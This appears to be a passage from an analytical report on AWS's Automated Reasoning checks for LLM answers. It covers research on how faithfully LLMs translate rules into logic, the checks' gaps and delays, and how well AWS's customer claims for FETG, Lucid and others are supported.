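Another approach is to translate the formula back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. An LLM wrote a formula for each rule, translated it back into English, and then wrote a second formula from that English. An SMT solver compared the two formulas, which matched for 45% to 66% of rules at first, depending on the LLM and the area of law, and for up to 95% after repairs.

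A match suggested that the formalization was correct but didn't guarantee it. A separate language model flagged 16% of the matching rules, and 28% of those that didn't match, because the English version seemed to contradict the original or be unrelated to it. These figures are rough because that model has known weaknesses. Amrollahi and colleagues also point out that if the first formula omits a condition and the second repeats the omission, the two will match. They formalized each rule alone, which can lose exceptions and definitions that appear elsewhere in a statute. The error with Ryanair's exception for denied boarding was of this kind.

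Choosing the most common of several formulas is not safe either. Acar and Goldweber had LLMs write multiple formulas for each of 20 cloud-security requirements, and experts judged which formulas were safe, meaning that enforcing them would let no violation through. Majority vote picked an unsafe formula in five of the 20 cases. Acar and Goldweber's own method ranks the formulas by strictness and has an LLM judge the difference between each formula and the next. The formulas it picked were safe in all 20 cases, but at least three of its picks in a further 152 cases were unsafe. The requirements were rules for configuring computer systems, so these rates may not apply to law or company policy.

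The lowest published success rates are for a less closely related task, LLM translation into a planning language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of these translations had the right meaning. The review rates the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low.

#### The translation of the answer

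AWS's main protection here is to compare several LLMs' translations of the same answer. Singh and colleagues tested related methods on 950 translations of reasoning problems. They measured how often each method would rank a faithful translation above an unfaithful one that gave the right verdict, where guessing scores 50%. Voting among five attempts scored 86%, and an LLM they trained for the task scored 96%. On a related set, translating back into English scored only 58%, much less than the Texas study might suggest. AWS's comparison may do better than 86% because it requires formulas from different LLMs to agree in meaning, which is stricter than a simple vote.

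Legal conclusions can also depend on unstated assumptions. One contract that Wang and colleagues studied allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Most readers would conclude that the recipient may not use it for purposes outside the agreement. Strictly, that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, 71 conclusions that legal readers had accepted no longer followed. If an LLM leaves such an assumption out of the formulas, the check returns Satisfiable for a sensible answer. If the LLM adds an assumption that the contract doesn't support, the check can return Valid for a wrong answer.

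The result can also vary between runs. The AWS consultancy tecRacer tested the checks on an invented insurer that covers vampire and zombie damage (*The cure?*, 2025). An answer about a client with 51 zombies was Valid in one run and "translation ambiguous" in another. tecRacer describes the inputs as identical, though the printed questions differ by one typo ("hold" and "held"). This is the less harmful kind of inconsistency, since the uncertain run ended without an approval.

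Part of an answer may never reach the solver. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* warns that a Valid finding covers only the claims that the LLMs translated. The finding lists the untranslated parts separately, and the customer has to look for them. AWS's sample code for combining findings makes them easy to miss because it ranks "no translations" as less serious than Valid. An answer with one Valid claim and one untranslated claim therefore gets an overall result of Valid.

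According to the same page, the checks may not run at all. With two of the three methods for calling them, a developer has to tag the text that needs checking. If the tags are missing, the request succeeds without an error message and the answer goes out unchecked. The only sign is a usage count of zero in the response.

#### The facts

AWS's documentation defines a Valid answer as one proven correct "given the premises and your policy rules". The premises usually come from the person asking. If a customer overstates their income, an answer can follow correctly from the premises and rules but still be wrong.

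A check can miss even an openly stated problem. In its user guide, AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The finding may be Valid if the policy model has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine. A reviewer could add that variable, but it would help only when students admit that the note is fake.

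## What results have customers reported?

AWS names two customers that have used the checks with PwC's help, the Australian education company First Education & Technology Group (FETG) and the carmaker Lucid Motors. PwC mentions the checks only in its account of FETG's project, which was a trial. The published figures for both customers cover time and effort. Neither PwC nor AWS has published how many wrong answers the checks caught or missed, or how often they delayed a correct one.

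### First Education & Technology Group

FETG runs MarsLadder, an AI learning platform that has to comply with Safer Technologies 4 Schools (ST4S), a framework of privacy and safety requirements for school software. PwC and FETG built a proof of concept to see whether Automated Reasoning checks could test MarsLadder's answers before students saw them. The fullest account is *Operationalising Responsible AI in Education* by Wang (2026), a senior manager at PwC Australia.

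The team reduced the main ST4S principles to ten if-then rules on personal data, student safety and other people's privacy. Software drafted the rules from policy documents, and people then refined them. PwC also wrote code that turns each finding into a decision about the answer. It tested the rules for errors and edge cases using several LLMs and a range of responses, but Wang reports no results.

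On 16 April 2026, AWS retold the project in a post about customers of the checks. The figures are the same as PwC's, but the wording is stronger:

| | Wang, February 2026 | AWS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Proof of concept | A system that "verifies every AI-generated response" |
| Effort to set up rules | "Early estimates" of up to 80% less | FETG "achieved" up to 80% less |
| Ongoing compliance work | "Early estimates" of 50% less | FETG "achieved" 50% less |
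| Delay | 8–13 seconds on average, later "as low as 1.5 seconds" depending on location | "Optimized from 8–13 seconds to 1.5 seconds" |
| Provable evidence of compliance | "Essential" in settings such as education | Education regulators "require" it |

AWS links to PwC's case study and adds no figures, so "achieved" is probably a rewording rather than a new measurement. FETG may have put the system into regular use between February and April, but the only public evidence is AWS's use of the present tense. Neither AWS nor Wang identifies an ST4S requirement for mathematical proof.

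PwC could have measured the first saving in a trial by comparing the hours its team spent on the ten rules with the hours a manual approach takes, although Wang gives neither number. The second saving is harder to measure because ongoing compliance work starts only once a system is in regular use, so the 50% must be largely a forecast.

PwC chose the checks partly because keyword filters and statistical classifiers miss breaches that depend on intent and context. An SMT solver may not help with this. Suppose one of the ten rules forbids asking students for personal information, and MarsLadder answers a maths question with "Which street do you live on? We can work out how far you walk to school." The LLM that translates the answer does the hard part, which is recognising this as a request for personal information. The solver then applies a one-step rule. The clearest gain is the record of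 which rule applied and why, which Wang also lists as a benefit.

### Response times

In PwC's first tests, the checks took up about 67% of the total response time. They added 8 to 13 seconds on average, so a student would have waited roughly 12 to 19 seconds for an answer. An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds, which they attribute to calling three LLMs for each check, so the trial's delay was typical.

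Students also couldn't start reading during the wait. The checks need the whole answer because a later phrase can change what an earlier one means. "You can share your phone number" becomes a different claim if the next words are "only with your parents". A finding based on the first half could be wrong, and the student would already have read that half. So PwC had to build a separate connection to the LLM that returns each answer only when it is complete.

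PwC then worked with AWS specialists from Seattle and cut the delay to as little as 1.5 seconds. That is a best case, whereas 8 to 13 seconds was an average, so the improvement for a typical answer may be smaller than the difference between the two figures. If the rest of the process took as long as before, a student would still wait about 5 to 8 seconds before seeing the first word.

The best case also depends on where the processing happens. When Wang's account appeared, AWS didn't yet offer the checks in Australia. But a signal takes only about a fifth of a second to cross the Pacific and back, so distance alone is unlikely to explain most of the original delay. Wang doesn't say what else the specialists changed, and some ways of saving time, such as comparing fewer translations, can let more wrong answers through, as AWS's benchmark showed.

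Answers that fail a check take longer still. A sample design in AWS's April post allows up to three rewrites, each followed by another check. At the trial's original speed, an answer rewritten three times would take about a minute.

### Lucid Motors

According to PwC's *Faster forecasts to fuel a data-driven future* (2025), Lucid's finance team now produces a forecast in less than a minute instead of weeks. PwC also reports that Lucid designed 14 uses of AI in ten weeks. AWS repeats both figures in its April post and adds that the team used Automated Reasoning checks to test whether outputs followed "predefined financial rules and constraints".

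PwC doesn't mention the checks in its case study. Neither does Aditya Baheti, Lucid's head of business finance, whom PwC and AWS both quote. Baheti credits the faster forecasts to tools that PwC's team built. AWS cut the part of the quotation that lists what PwC and AWS each contributed. In it, Baheti names machine-learning models, finance experience and agent OS (PwC's software for coordinating AI agents) from PwC, and "scale and security" from AWS.

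AWS may still be right that the project used the checks. A check lasting seconds would fit into a one-minute forecast, and PwC could easily have left a technical detail out of a case study aimed at finance executives. But the checks can't have made the forecasts faster to generate, because they add a step. They could have saved time in reviewing the forecasts, though neither company gives a figure.

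People from Lucid and PwC also discussed the project on a panel at re:Invent in December 2025. No transcript appears to be public, but ZenML's database of AI case studies has a summary, *Scaling Finance Operations with Agentic AI in a High-Growth EV Manufacturer* (2025). ZenML describes all 14 uses as proofs of concept and reports that Lucid had deployed agent OS only the week before the conference. AWS makes the project sound much further along, writing that Lucid "scaled 14 AI use cases across the enterprise". PwC's description falls somewhere in between, mentioning both prototyping and deploying.

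ZenML mentions automated reasoning in only one sentence, crediting its use in the "agent core" with helping to keep outputs logically consistent. This could refer to the checks or to AgentCore, a separate AWS service for running AI agents. The sentence is weak support for AWS's claim, but there seems to be no other support from outside AWS.

#### Could a rule check have caught the tax-credit error?

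ZenML also describes a mistake in one of Lucid's forecasts. A US tax credit for electric cars ended on 30 September 2025, which gave people a reason to buy before the deadline and left fewer buyers for the months after. The forecasting model treated this as a yearly pattern, so people had to correct its assumptions about September and the last quarter.

A check against ordinary financial rules would probably have missed the error. In an invented example, the policy model has two rules. Annual sales must equal the sum of the four quarters, and the company can't sell more cars than it builds or has in stock. A forecast for the next year gives quarterly sales of 5,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 2,000 cars, and a total of 20,000. If the company can build enough cars, the forecast breaks neither rule, and the stated total is Valid. The forecast has none of the "logical inconsistencies" that AWS wrote the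 checks catch, but the jump in the third quarter is still wrong, because there will be no tax deadline that year.

The finance team could add a rule that the tax credit affects demand only in 2025. That would catch the error if it came back, but anyone who knew to write the rule could also have corrected the model directly. A more general rule would be more useful:

`(=> treatedAsAnnual onApprovedList)`

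Under this rule, a forecast may treat an event as annual only if the event is on a list that the finance team has approved. A forecast that relied on a yearly tax deadline would break it, even if nobody had thought about tax credits when writing the rule. But the forecast would have to state its assumptions in words, because the checks work only on text and a table of sales figures wouldn't show why September was high.

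Even then, a forecast could pass every check and still be very inaccurate. Lucid's team was aiming for 80% accuracy as a starting point, according to ZenML, which doesn't explain how the team measured accuracy.

### Other named clients

PwC's press release of December 2024 quoted two clients, neither of whom mentioned the Automated Reasoning checks. Joe Davis, chief information officer of the oil and gas producer Continental Resources, praised PwC's experience in building AI products for Continental's needs. Raj Nair, chief information officer of the health insurer WellSense, praised PwC's industry knowledge and AWS's choice of models, flexibility and security.

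PwC is also a customer, according to Amazon (2024), but it doesn't appear to have published any results from using the checks internally. In July 2026, four PwC reports turned out to contain invented sources, according to Dina (2026) in *PwC and AWS form a new group*. There is no sign that PwC had run the checks on those reports. The checks might not have helped anyway, since they test text against rules and don't look up whether a source exists.

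Bank of Montreal is close to the kind of regulated client PwC had in mind in 2024. At re:Invent 2025, Ram Peddu, the bank's chief data analytics officer for risk and finance, described its work with PwC on AI tools built on Amazon Bedrock. Peddu said the numbers had to be right "even to the decimal levels" and gave the example of letting an AI agent make accounting entries only below a threshold, perhaps $100. A solver handles that sort of rule well. But nobody mentions Automated Reasoning checks in *AWS re:Invent 2025-PwC & BMO*, a machine-made transcript published by Kazuya. The talk lasted only about 20 minutes, so this is weak evidence that the bank doesn't use them.

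### Finance, pharmaceuticals and utilities

No customer has been publicly named as using the checks for any of the three uses in the 2025 joint post (classifying AI under the EU AI Act, reviewing pharmaceutical marketing and managing power outages), and no results have been published for these uses. In its April 2026 post, AWS attributed them to "organizations", "professional services firms" and "utility operators". AWS used "professional services firms" for pharmaceuticals, which describes companies like PwC that build such products, not the drug companies that would use them. The unnamed drug company that uses PwC's Orchestrator may not have a version with the checks.

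News from re:Invent 2026, which ended on 3 December, doesn't appear to change this. On the opening day, PwC (2026) announced another three-year agreement with AWS, to set up an Intelligent Cloud Group. Dina reports that the group will help companies use AI agents, starting with drug makers, healthcare, banks, and energy and utilities. The only early client Dina names is Norfolk Southern, a railway. On its event page, PwC promised real examples from several industries, including life sciences and utilities, but named no customers.

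Amazon announced new work on automated reasoning at its re:Invent conference. Its *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) lists AWS Greenlight, a service for keeping AI agents within set limits, and a technique for finding rare software bugs. Both are separate from Automated Reasoning checks.

### Customers without PwC

AWS reports that two customers that worked without PwC saved time on checking. It says Amazon Logistics, which is part of Amazon, cut its reviews of vehicle charger proposals from about 8 hours to minutes, and PitCrew, which supplies AI agents to financial firms, cut manual cross-referencing from two weeks to 30 minutes. AWS also describes three PitCrew agents that use the checks in production, which is more than PwC has claimed for FETG or Lucid. AWS gives no error rate for Amazon Logistics or PitCrew.
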